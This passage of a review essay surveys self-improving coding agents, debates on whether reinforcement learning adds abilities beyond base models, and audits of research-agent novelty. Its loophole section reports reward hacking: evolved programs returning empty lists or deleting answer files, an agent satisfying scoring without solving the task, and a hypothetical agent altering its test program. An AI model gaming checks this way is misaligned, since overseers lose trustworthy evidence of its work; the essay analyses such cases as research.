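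These changes were therefore new to the system but already on record, and most of the underlying ideas were probably in the models' training data. The exact combination may have been new, as it is in about 60% of patents, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. The final score is also consistent with rediscovery, because after 80 rounds the system performed about as well as an agent that people had already built with known techniques. That agent, the best open-source one whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, used the same language model and solved 51% of the same 200 tasks.

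### Do failures steer the changes?

An agent that works out a remedy for a particular failure should fix that failure more often than its other failures. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), Rong He tested this with the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs. The test relies on the system choosing one of the failed tasks at random. Suppose a parent agent fails 40 tasks and its child solves four of them. If the choice of task made no difference to the edit, the chosen task would have a 4 in 40 chance of being among the four.

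Adding up these chances over 145 modifications gives an expected 16.4 repairs of the chosen task, compared with 12 actual repairs. Children solved 8.3% of the chosen tasks and 11.6% of their parents' other failures, a difference that could be due to chance. The test had an 89% probability of detecting an advantage of eight percentage points, so a large steering effect is unlikely.

The proposals suggest why. Early in the SWE-bench run, o1 proposed the same change after three different failures from two software projects, an editor that could change a range of lines. It might have proposed this for almost any agent with such a basic editing tool. The agent that carried out the proposal never saw the failure.

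The average edit in that run raised the score by only 1.1 points. A typical edit fixed about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. Rong He then simulated the run with edits that had no effect on average, but varied as much as the real ones and went through the same selection. In the median simulation, the best agent reached 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. Because the simulation took its spread of edits from the real run, it shows only that selection could have produced the rise.

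Better agents didn't make better edits either. But when agents edited themselves, 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working child, compared with 33% when the starting agent made every edit. Self-modification may therefore have helped by producing more working candidates to choose from.

The failures may still have been useful. o1 was instructed to propose general improvements, and an edit that helped equally with every failure would show no advantage for the chosen one. Feedback can steer edits, as in a separate experiment where a small model, Qwen3-4B, revised its own written instructions. It repaired a failure 20 percentage points more often after seeing that failure than after seeing another of the same type, although a second small model showed no clear effect. Even undirected changes can add up to something new, as they do in biological evolution.

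### Comparing agents by the tasks they solve

The Darwin Gödel Machine records which tasks each agent solves but reduces this to a single score when choosing parents. Suppose there are ten tasks, and agent A solves tasks 1 to 5 while agent B solves tasks 4 to 8. Both score 0.5, so with equal numbers of children they have the same weight. A behavioural measure would separate them. The Jaccard distance between two sets is

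1 − (tasks that both solve) / (tasks that at least one solves)

A and B solve eight different tasks between them, two of which they both solve, so the distance is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. B solves three tasks that A doesn't, which makes it worth keeping even though it hasn't raised the best score.

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, use a similar measure to choose parents. They write each agent's results as a list of ones and zeros and compute the cosine distance between lists, which is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 for A and B. An agent's novelty is its average distance from its four nearest neighbours in the archive, as in novelty search. The system then picks the agents with the highest values of

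performance × √novelty

Weng and colleagues intend novelty to have only a mild influence, but it can easily outweigh performance. An agent that solves 60% of the tasks with a novelty of 0.1 scores 0.19, while one that solves 50% with a novelty of 0.6 scores 0.39.

Their system solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for their version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which used the same models and produced about as many agents. But the system's agents could also learn from the edits and failures of others in their group, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the novelty score. Both systems also switched to a stronger model for the last third of the run, which probably explains part of the rise from the initial 20%.

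Distance between task sets is also a flawed measure, because it counts losses as well as gains. An agent that solves only tasks 1 and 2 is at a Jaccard distance of 0.6 from A, even though A solves both of those tasks too. Counting the tasks that no earlier agent had solved would avoid this, much as ANNECS counts newly solved obstacle courses, but with ten tasks the count could never exceed ten.

Chance is a more serious problem, because a language model's output varies from run to run and two copies of one agent may solve different tasks. In an extreme case, each copy has an even chance of solving each of many tasks. About a quarter of the tasks are then solved by both copies and about three quarters by at least one, so the distance between the copies is about 0.67, almost as large as the distance between A and B. Real agents solve some tasks nearly every time and others never, so the distance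 between copies is smaller, but researchers would have to run the same agent several times to measure it.

### What the successors change

Most later systems keep the archive and the fixed language model. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes this line of work as a search through designs for the agent's harness, the program around the model. The systems differ in how they choose parents, what they allow agents to edit, what evidence they use to guide edits, and how they evaluate the result.

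The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants do. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, 2026) found that the scores guiding the Darwin Gödel Machine were only weakly correlated with the success of an agent's best descendant (0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot). The Huxley version instead pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose each agent attempts 10 tasks. If an agent solves 6 and its two children solve 4 and 2, the pooled rate is 12/30, or 0.4. An agent that solves only 4 but has children that solve 6 and 8 gets 18/30, or 0.6, so it is more likely to be chosen as a parent.

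This comes closer to recognising what Taylor called door-opening innovations, which are valuable for what they make possible later. But it still measures success, and a family of agents can succeed through lucky later edits that do not depend on the ancestor. The gain over the Darwin version was also small. The Huxley version's best agent solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, two more tasks than the Darwin version's best agent (53.3%), although the Huxley version needed less than half the computing time.

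In the Darwin version, people wrote the procedure that turns a failure into a proposal, and the agents can't change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts this procedure into the code that agents may edit. The resulting system did about as well as the original on Polyglot and could also work on tasks other than coding. Its accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for a human-designed reviewer. It started at 0% only because the agent's answers were in the wrong format, so part of the rise came from fixing that.

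The agents also gave themselves a lasting memory and a way of tracking their performance. Both are familiar techniques, and the 2025 paper on the Darwin version had already listed memory among the parts that people build into agents by hand. More interestingly, some of these changes worked outside the subject where they arose. Agents that had developed on paper review and robotics produced better graders for mathematics olympiad solutions, whereas the starting agent made almost no progress in 50 rounds. This is evidence of a more general skill at making improvements, though here too the starting grader had scored zero because of its format. The rules for choosing parents and testing agents stayed fixed in the main experiments, and *Hyperagents* does not claim to have shown unlimited or accelerating improvement.

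In the earlier systems, an edit usually starts from one agent's failure on one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent more evidence by adding two kinds of comparison. An agent may see its own attempts at two different tasks, which can reveal a recurring weakness. Or it may see how an agent from another branch of the family tree handled a task that the first agent failed, in which case it adapts the other agent's approach to its own code.

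With the same number of tests and edits, the best Mendel agent solved 93.2% of a set of Polyglot tasks and the best Huxley agent solved 77.9%, both starting from 50.8%. Without comparisons between branches, the Mendel system reached 74.6%. Differences of a few points are probably noise, since this reduced system scored slightly below the Huxley version despite still having a kind of comparison that the Huxley version lacks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their budget allowed few repeated runs.

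An agent that learns from another branch recombines existing abilities, and comparing the tasks each agent solves can show whether it also gained a new one. Suppose that, on a benchmark of ten tasks, agent A solves tasks 1 to 5 and learns from agent B, which solves tasks 4 to 8. If their descendant solves tasks 1 to 8, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but the archive covers no new tasks because A or B already solved each one. If the descendant also solves task 9, the combination has produced an ability that neither agent had.

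*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator evolve as well. It pairs agents that do a task with agents that judge the results, such as a programmer with a code reviewer. Each judge stays fixed for a period of the search. A challenger then replaces it only by doing better on a separate set of examples with known answers, such as code changes that people had accepted or rejected. On DeepSWE, a software benchmark, the best agent solved 82.1% of tasks that the search had not used, compared with 75.0% for a version with a fixed evaluator.

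An evaluator that improves could detect abilities that a fixed benchmark cannot measure. But, as with AURORA after retraining, scores from different judges are not on the same scale. Iacob and colleagues therefore delete every result that depended on the old judge and rescore agents when the search returns to them. The known answers still limit how far the judges can change, because a judge would lose marks for correctly valuing something people had rejected.

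### When a loophole looks like an invention

A search that rewards a high score will also reward any trick that produces one. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues collected examples from researchers across the field in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). One program-repair system had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked only whether the output was in order. The system made the program return an empty list, which is always in order. In another case, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers, and the evolved program deleted the file. Simulated creatures meant to evolve fast movement grew tall and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed.

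Such a trick can pass as an innovation because it usually scores very well and is unlike anything earlier in the run. A quality-diversity archive would keep it as the best of its kind. Comparing the sets of tasks that agents solve wouldn't expose it either. If an agent altered the test program so that all ten tasks counted as solved, its Jaccard distance from agent A would be 0.5, and it would appear to have gained five abilities.

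The same collection also includes a surprising result that was a real solution. Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot had a cell in its map for walking with no foot touching the ground, which the researchers thought was impossible. The search found a gait in which the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. This gait would still pass a stricter test of walking, because the robot does move forward without using its feet, whereas the empty list would fail a stricter test of sorting. A loophole may be new if nobody knew it existed, but it isn't a new solution to the task.

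In a side experiment on false statements by language models, a Darwin Gödel Machine agent satisfied the scoring without solving the problem. AI research agents take similar shortcuts. In the main coding experiments, o1 received the benchmark's hidden tests when it wrote its proposals, so it could have passed on the answers. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

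Testing the agents on other benchmarks and with other models gives stronger evidence. The agent that had developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%, and a trick specific to SWE-bench could not explain that. It also kept its advantage with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks compared with the starting agent's 19.0%. The agent that had developed on Polyglot with o3-mini had little advantage when it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It solved 33.3% of Polyglot and the starting agent solved 32.0%, so most of its changes had probably made up for weaknesses of o3-mini. Such changes are legitimate, but they achieve less than a generally better way to write code would.

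Iacob and colleagues try to close loopholes during the search. After replacing a judge, they collect the AI-written papers or code changes it had accepted and reward later judges for rejecting them. In the paper-writing experiment, this produced a reviewer that was equally strict with human-written and AI-written papers, whereas earlier reviewers had been too lenient with the AI-written ones. But the method assumes everything the old judge accepted from an AI was bad. If one of those papers contained a good new idea, a later judge would be rewarded for rejecting it.

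## Can a system gain abilities that its starting model lacked?

The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its success rate on software tasks from 20% to 50% by rewriting the program around a language model, without changing the model itself. The model may have been able to solve those extra tasks all along, given better tools. Training the model itself raises the same doubt, because training may add an ability or only bring out one that was already there. Some mathematical results seem to show that a closed system can't gain anything.

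### Two ceilings

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Suppose a program L bits long runs with no input and no randomness. Anyone who has the program and knows the number of steps, t, can reproduce its output. Writing t in binary takes about log₂ t digits, so

K(output after t steps) ≤ L + log₂ t + a small correction

The correction covers the instructions for counting steps and for marking where the number t ends. If a program of a billion bits runs for 10¹⁸ steps, log₂ t is about 60. The complexity of its output can therefore exceed the program's length by little more than 60 bits, however long and varied that output looks.

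Even under this bound, a very short program can eventually output a proof of every provable theorem by listing all possible texts in order of length. The bound allows this because a long proof appears only after so many steps that log₂ t is about as large as the proof's length. However, the program has no way to pick out the texts worth keeping.

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, sets a different limit, on the problems that a system could solve with unlimited time. Lu considers tasks with a yes-or-no answer for every input, such as deciding whether a number is prime. The agent can consult a resource, A, that answers certain questions, and it may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that proposes improvements. Lu's theorem is that if the whole process always stops with the right answer, some program with access to A could already solve the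 task before the agent changed itself.

The proof is that a single fixed program can store the agent's code and memory as data, carry out every step and rewrite, and return the same answer, using only A.

The theorem assumes that the agent is deterministic, that its answers must be exactly right, and that a program with access to A could carry out each rewrite. A must also include every outside source the agent consults. If the agent gets answers from another source, E, the ceiling rises to whatever A and E make possible together. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, these resources would include the language model, the software projects and the test results.

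Lu sets no limit on time or memory, so even without a special resource, C(A) contains every yes-or-no task that any computer program can solve. An agent that can write and run simple programs therefore has the same ceiling as the most capable successor it could build. The theorem excludes some tasks, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop, but it has almost no bearing on practical progress.

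Lu makes this point with an agent that has a slow method for some task and stores its answers in a table. The range of inputs it can answer quickly keeps growing without limit, while C(A) stays the same.

### Information from outside, and from computing

An agent may be able to compute every possible answer without knowing which is right. In one of Lu's examples, a teacher has chosen one of eight rules. Each rule selects a different subset of the last three binary digits of a number, and the answer is yes if an odd number of the selected digits are 1. Asking about 1, 2 and 4 identifies the rule, because each has a single 1 in binary. Asking about 3, 5 and 6 leaves two candidates, because the answers for 3 and 5 already determine the answer for 6. The agent learns only from answers it could not have worked out from earlier ones.

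Experiments can supply such answers. For example, the evolved circuit that became a radio receiver responded to a real signal from a nearby monitor. AlphaEvolve's evaluators, by contrast, are ordinary code, so including one in the closed system raises the complexity bound by at most the length of that code, however many candidates it scores.

A system can learn a great deal from results that its own code already implied. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The rules of chess and the training method are simple to describe, so by Kolmogorov complexity the trained network contains hardly more information than the short program that produces it. But the network plays better than any person, and storing what it has learned takes megabytes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* resolves this conflict by measuring information for an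 observer with limited computing time. An observer with unlimited time could derive the trained network from the short program, but anyone else has to do thousands of hours of computing or be given the result.

The paper's measure, epiplexity, starts from some data X and a time limit T. Among all programs P that run within the limit, it takes the one that minimises

length of P + average number of bits needed to store X with the help of P

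The length of this best program is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that the observer can find. The other term measures the part that still looks random to the observer.

A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a neural network on the data and add up how far its loss on each new batch exceeds the final network's loss on the same batch. If the losses are 10, 7, 6 and 5 bits, and the final network's loss is 5 bits on every batch, the estimate is 5 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 8 bits. For random data the loss never falls, so the estimate is zero. The paper also gives a more rigorous method, which typically takes two to ten times as long.

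To test the measure, the researchers trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 on-off cells after 48 updates, using three update rules of the same kind as Rule 110. Under Rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the result, so the data contained little structure and little randomness. Under Rule 30, they made no progress, and the data looked entirely random. Under Rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, which indicates high epiplexity. The three rules are equally short, so Kolmogorov complexity barely distinguishes them.

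Computation alone can therefore give a limited observer, including a system that learns from its own results, something to learn. This refutes the argument that a closed system can't gain anything, but it doesn't show that a particular system has gained something useful, since epiplexity measures structure of any kind. AlphaZero did gain something useful, because its network could play good chess in a realistic amount of time only after training.

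### How many attempts count?

For language models, researchers usually limit the number of attempts instead of the time. The training they want to assess is most often reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program rewards those with the right final answer. The base model is the model before this training.

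Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a base model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 256 independent attempts succeeds (its pass@256) is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Training that raises its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) to 60% makes it far more useful, but may only have revealed an ability the model already had.

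In practice p is unknown, so researchers draw n samples, count the correct ones, c, and use an estimator that Mark Chen and colleagues published in 2021:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n, so the fraction is the share of k-sample groups with no correct sample. With ten samples, two of them correct, there are 120 possible groups of three, and 56 of them contain no correct sample. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Researchers then average this estimate over all problems in a benchmark.

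That average can rise for small k and fall for large k. Suppose there are two problems and training improves the model on one but makes it lose the other:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, right 1% of the time on both | 1% | 92% |
| Trained model, right 60% of the time on one and never on the other | 30% | 50% |

### Base models that overtake trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The study compared published models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their base models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

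In one of the study's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. On AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that a model trained from it could solve. Making the trained model's output more random, to match the base model's variety, didn't close the gap.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it might have produced them itself. The evidence for this finding is thin, covering 16 solutions to each of only two problems.

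The training method offers an explanation. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe how the widely used GRPO algorithm compares the solutions in a group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of four solutions is correct, it gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is set to zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The model is therefore least likely to learn from the problems that would extend its abilities most. At a success rate of 1%, for example, a group of eight solutions has only an 8% chance of containing a correct one.

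### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1024 of about 64%. Language models don't guess that way, but some of their correct answers could still come from faulty reasoning.

Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether correct answers came from valid reasoning or lucky guesses. Among the hardest GSM8K questions (school word problems) that the base model ever got right, 24 of 25 had at least one correct solution with valid reasoning. For the trained model, the figure was 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME questions, the base model had valid reasoning in five of the six clear cases and the trained model in four of six. These samples are small, but nothing in them suggests that lucky guesses favoured the base model. The programming results are stronger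 evidence, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the base models caught up there too.

The objection remains, however. Cai and colleagues cite other studies that also examined the reasoning and concluded that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning. The two findings are compatible, since training could make valid solutions much more common even if the base model occasionally produced them.

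The number of attempts also matters. Given enough attempts, even random typing would produce a valid solution, just as a program that lists every text eventually outputs every proof. A base model's success within 256 attempts is informative only because it is practical to run that many.

### What longer training adds

The 2025 project ProRL made the best-known case against Yue and colleagues, reporting that reinforcement learning could extend the set of problems a model can solve if training ran much longer. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives this some support. Much of the early gain in that study came from putting answers in the required format. Another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient grading, which suggests a modest improvement in reasoning. But single-attempt accuracy doesn't show that the model was unable to solve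 those problems before training. The same paper examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model answered correctly only after training, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested 20 published models, including ProRL's second version, against the models they had started from. Each model attempted each problem eight times with a limit on the length of its answers. Yang split the change in pass@1 into three parts:

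- Finishing is answering before the limit.
- Reliability is being right more often after finishing.
- Reach is solving problems that the starting model finished and got wrong all eight times, minus the same count in the other direction.

At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. When the starting model had enough tokens, most of the gain was in reliability. Reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

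Even this small figure may be partly due to chance, because a model can miss a problem eight times and solve it on the ninth. Yang checked 121 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. The starting model solved 87 of them when given 56 more attempts. In another 22, the trained model's advantage disappeared when both models tried again, and in nine the answers differed only in form, which left three cases. A second check, with each model at the length limit used in its training, confirmed two cases out of 23.

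With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, as in its training, the ProRL model's whole gain on physics problems came from finishing its answers. Across the 20 models, longer training had little connection with greater reach. These results are evidence against ProRL's general claim, but they don't completely refute it. ProRL's model solved three problems in at least half of its attempts that its starting model always got wrong, and the reverse was true of none. Its reach would also rise to 6.7 points if Yang counted problems that the starting model never solved but on which it sometimes reached the token limit. Most of the 20 models are also small, and many started from a model that had already learned from a stronger one, so they may have had less left to gain.

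### A few decisive words

If the base model already has the ability, a better way of sampling its answers might replace training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reported that one such method, power sampling, worked about as well as the reinforcement learning method GRPO on mathematics, programming and science questions when each question was attempted once. Power sampling favours complete answers to which the model already assigns a high probability. For example, raising probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.84 and 0.16.

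On the harder problems in AIME, however, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that power sampling gave no consistent improvement, while reinforcement learning raised a small model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then let the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. These replacements occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain.

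The roughly 4% of tokens borrowed from the trained model may have been the hard choices, so their small share doesn't show that the base model had about 96% of the ability. A weak chess player who gets a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 might win many more games while still lacking the grandmaster's skill. When the researchers instead used the base model's own most probable token at those positions, pass@1 reached only 14.7%, compared with 18.4% for the borrowed tokens. The trained model was therefore improving the choice of tokens, not just making the choices more decisive.

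The borrowed tokens also preserved variety. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. Reinforcement learning may therefore teach some good decisions while discarding alternatives that would have worked.

### Learning to combine skills

The best evidence for new abilities comes from artificial tasks, where researchers control what a model knows beforehand. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used functions that change a string of letters. One function might reverse the string and another might double it, so applying both to "cat" gives "tac" and then "tactac". The model first learned individual functions, then trained with reinforcement learning on problems that used one function or two in a row. The researchers' data on Hugging Face include tests with chains of eight. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the model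 had acquired a new skill by combining old ones.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reused their 24 functions, added ten ways of routing results between them, and also found large improvements at several chain lengths. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* addresses the pass@k objection more directly. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew all of its training data. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

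Other experiments found that the skill doesn't always appear. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often solved more than 69% of problems that needed one of two mathematical skills, but almost always failed when a problem needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model practised arithmetic problems with three to five linked parts. It improved a lot if its earlier training had included two-part examples, but not at all if that training had included only single-part ones. The paper notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

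The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained models to write simulations that they could almost never write beforehand. The models could then combine what they had learned, and the paper suggests that joining pieces of code is easier than inventing new steps in a mathematical argument. But when a problem needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising a special repeating motion, their success rate stayed near zero. *OMEGA* also found almost no success with new strategies. In Boden's terms, these models became better at combining and exploring but showed little sign of transforming.

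A model can generate its own training data for combining functions. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a controller prompts the model to apply one string function at a time to its own previous answer. The recorded steps then become the training target for solving the whole chain at once. Nobody supplies correct intermediate answers, so mistakes accumulate. If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, only about 81% of its four-step targets will be fully correct.

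### Help from a stronger model

Outside help can be more reliable than reinforcement learning alone for extending what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

A small amount of outside help may be enough for a system to gain abilities that its starting model lacked. In each round of Cai and colleagues' method, the model attempts every training problem up to 256 times. A teacher model then supplies worked solutions to ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it never solved, and reinforcement learning follows. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models, across five models and three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. When every attempt at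 a problem fails, the model has nothing to learn from, and the teacher's solutions got it past that point.

In *Evolutionary Task Discovery* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the outside model, OpenAI's o4-mini, writes problems that combine skills in new ways. The system keeps those that the model in training solves sometimes but not always. Average pass@8 across five benchmarks rose from 55.1% to 61.6%, but eight attempts are too few to show that the starting model couldn't have solved the extra problems. In both systems, some of the ability may also have come from the outside model, so they are weak evidence that a system can improve this way on its own.

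### The dispute in late 2026

The 2026 results support Yue and colleagues' description of ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems better than their broader conclusion. This training mostly makes a model finish more answers and use solutions it could already find. On artificial tasks, reinforcement learning can also build combinations that were practically out of reach, at least under favourable conditions.

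Researchers have mostly tested models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. The leading companies train much larger models for longer and rarely release the base models, so outsiders can't run the same comparison on them. AI systems have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, but a proof alone doesn't show whether the ability came from the base model, its later training or the search procedure used with it.

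Even training that only improves reliability could lead to new abilities over several rounds. Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time at each of two independent steps, so it completes a task that needs both 0.01% of the time. Its pass@256 is then about 2.5%, and reinforcement learning would almost never have a success to reward. If training on the separate steps raises each success rate to 60%, the model completes the combined task 36% of the time. A group of eight attempts then has a 97% chance of containing a success, which the next round of training can reward. This calculation assumes that the model tries to join the steps. In *Select and Improve*, a model that had learned the separate parts made progress on longer problems only when its earlier training had included examples of joining two parts.

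## Do AI research agents invent methods or combine known ones?

A system can achieve a lot by getting better at combining known steps. AI research agents let us test whether systems also do anything else. They receive a technical goal, such as training a more accurate model, and plan, run and interpret their own experiments. Several audits in 2026 found that these agents combine known techniques and almost never invent one, but one study rated agents as more novel than human gold medalists. AI models made most of these judgments, so the value of the findings depends on how well such models agree with people.

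### Do model judges agree with people?

In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) ran agents on ten past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a dataset. The tasks included recognising leaf diseases in photographs, grading essays and predicting the air pressure in a ventilator. Each run had a limit of eight hours and ten episodes. An episode starts with a new plan and ends when the resulting code runs and gets a valid score.

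Three students with machine-learning experience rated 300 episodes by how much each one differed from everything earlier in its run:

- 0: repeats an earlier approach with little or no change
- 1: recombines parts that the run has already used
- 2: adds something new within the same general approach, such as a different training algorithm
- 3: does both at once
- 4: changes the representation, the objective or the kind of task

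The scale uses Boden's terms, and its top score, 4, is called "transformational", but the standard is much lower than hers. A run can earn a 4 by replacing one standard type of neural network with another that it hasn't used before. The three raters agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Bhushan and colleagues then compared automatic ratings with the human ones using Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

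ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of item i. Suppose people rank five episodes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a judge ranks the same episodes 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

| Automatic rating | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.73 |
| GLM-5 or DeepSeek V3.2 as judge | 0.70 |
| Embedding distance to the nearest earlier episode | 0.64 |
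| Embedding distance to the average of earlier episodes | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller model, as judge | 0.54 |
| Share of concepts not seen earlier in the run | 0.51 |

GPT-5, the best judge, did well, but only modestly better than a simple distance. Its ranks account for about 54% of the variation in people's ranks (0.73 squared), compared with about 41% for the nearest-neighbour distance. That distance is the archive novelty score with one neighbour, so this is also decent evidence that the archive score tracks what people mean by "different from before", at least for short runs of machine-learning code. The small judge did worse than the distance, so using a language model doesn't guarantee better ratings.

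Bhushan and colleagues cite *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2026), by Li-Chun Lu and colleagues, for the criticism that automatic creativity metrics tend to reward a new style over a new concept and that their scores shift when the prompt changes slightly. The GPT-5 judge was reasonably resistant to both problems. Removing the examples from its instructions lowered the correlation only to 0.68, and removing other parts lowered it less. The judge didn't give undeserved marks to longer plans or code, and it didn't favour GPT-5's own work. It scored GPT-5's episodes 0.13 points higher than a second judge, DeepSeek, did, and those of another model, Qwen3-32B, 0.30 points higher.

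These checks don't show whether the judge's scores are too high or too low, because a rank correlation ignores the level of the scores. If a judge added one point to every rating, the correlation would stay the same, but every routine episode would be counted as a recombination. The result therefore supports claims about order, such as that novelty falls during a run, much better than it supports a count of how many solutions are inventions. The raters also had to compare each episode with at most nine others from the same run. Nobody asked them to judge whether it was new to the record, which takes far more knowledge.

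Using the validated judge, Bhushan and colleagues found that novelty fell as runs went on, both for the agents and for the people whose competition entries they analysed. Some of this decline is expected, because later episodes have more earlier ones to differ from. But the agents' habits changed too. In the Qwen agent's reasoning, the share of classified instances that considered fundamentally different approaches fell from about 75% to about 25%, while the share devoted to tuning rose from about 15% to over half. Changes in novelty from one episode to the next had almost no correlation with changes in performance (−0.02 for GPT-5 and −0.11 for people).

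### More novel than gold medallists

To compare agents with people, Bhushan and colleagues collected a much larger reference set of between 877 and 3,747 public notebooks, documents containing people's code, for each competition. For each agent solution, they used embeddings of short summaries to find the most similar notebooks. GPT-5 then judged the solution on six aspects, including its core algorithm, how it represents the data and how it divides up the problem. An aspect counts as different only if it differs from every retrieved notebook. The score runs from 0, for a variant of something a person had done, to 4, for a fundamentally different approach.

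| Solutions | Average novelty |
|---|---|
| Agents' solutions to a different competition | 2.39 |
| GPT-5 agents | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-32B agents, in two frameworks | 0.84 and 0.80 |
| People's gold-medal notebooks | 0.74 |
| People's silver-medal notebooks | 0.52 |
| People's bronze-medal notebooks | 0.29 |

GPT-5 agents scored almost twice as high as gold medallists, but only 21% of their runs performed well enough for a medal of any colour.

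A score of 1 means the solution uses the same overall strategy as a person's solution, with one meaningful tweak that none of the retrieved notebooks had. A score of 2 means it has one major difference, such as a different family of models. The average GPT-5 solution scores between 1 and 2, which is some way short of a new method.

The medallists are also an odd comparison group because they wrote their notebooks after each competition had closed, when anyone could study the leaderboard and the solutions others had shared. Reusing what had worked was the obvious way to reach medal level by then, so low novelty is to be expected. Bhushan and colleagues compared each human notebook only with earlier ones, but compared the agents' work with the whole collection. This difference favours the humans, so it can't explain the agents' lead in novelty.

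The top row of the table is a control. The researchers took solutions that agents had written for one competition and scored them as entries in another with a different kind of data, such as an image classifier entered in an essay-grading contest. These mismatched solutions had an average novelty score of 2.39. Agents scored well below that on their own tasks, so Bhushan and colleagues conclude that the agents' novelty is not aimless. I think this is right but incomplete, because the control also shows that a solution can get a high novelty score by being unsuited to the problem. Human solutions that won higher medals were more novel, but highly novel agent solutions often performed poorly, so part of the GPT-5 score may come from methods that people had good reason to avoid.

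The agents could find unusual approaches but couldn't tell which ones were worth pursuing. In one run on leaf diseases, the agent began with a conventional approach and by its fourth episode had one that earned the maximum novelty score of 4. It kept refining that approach to the end, and its accuracy stayed the same for six episodes in a row. Bhushan and colleagues examined 92 episodes that were among the most novel and the worst performing. In 80 of them the agent continued with the same approach, and the median improvement in the next episode was zero.

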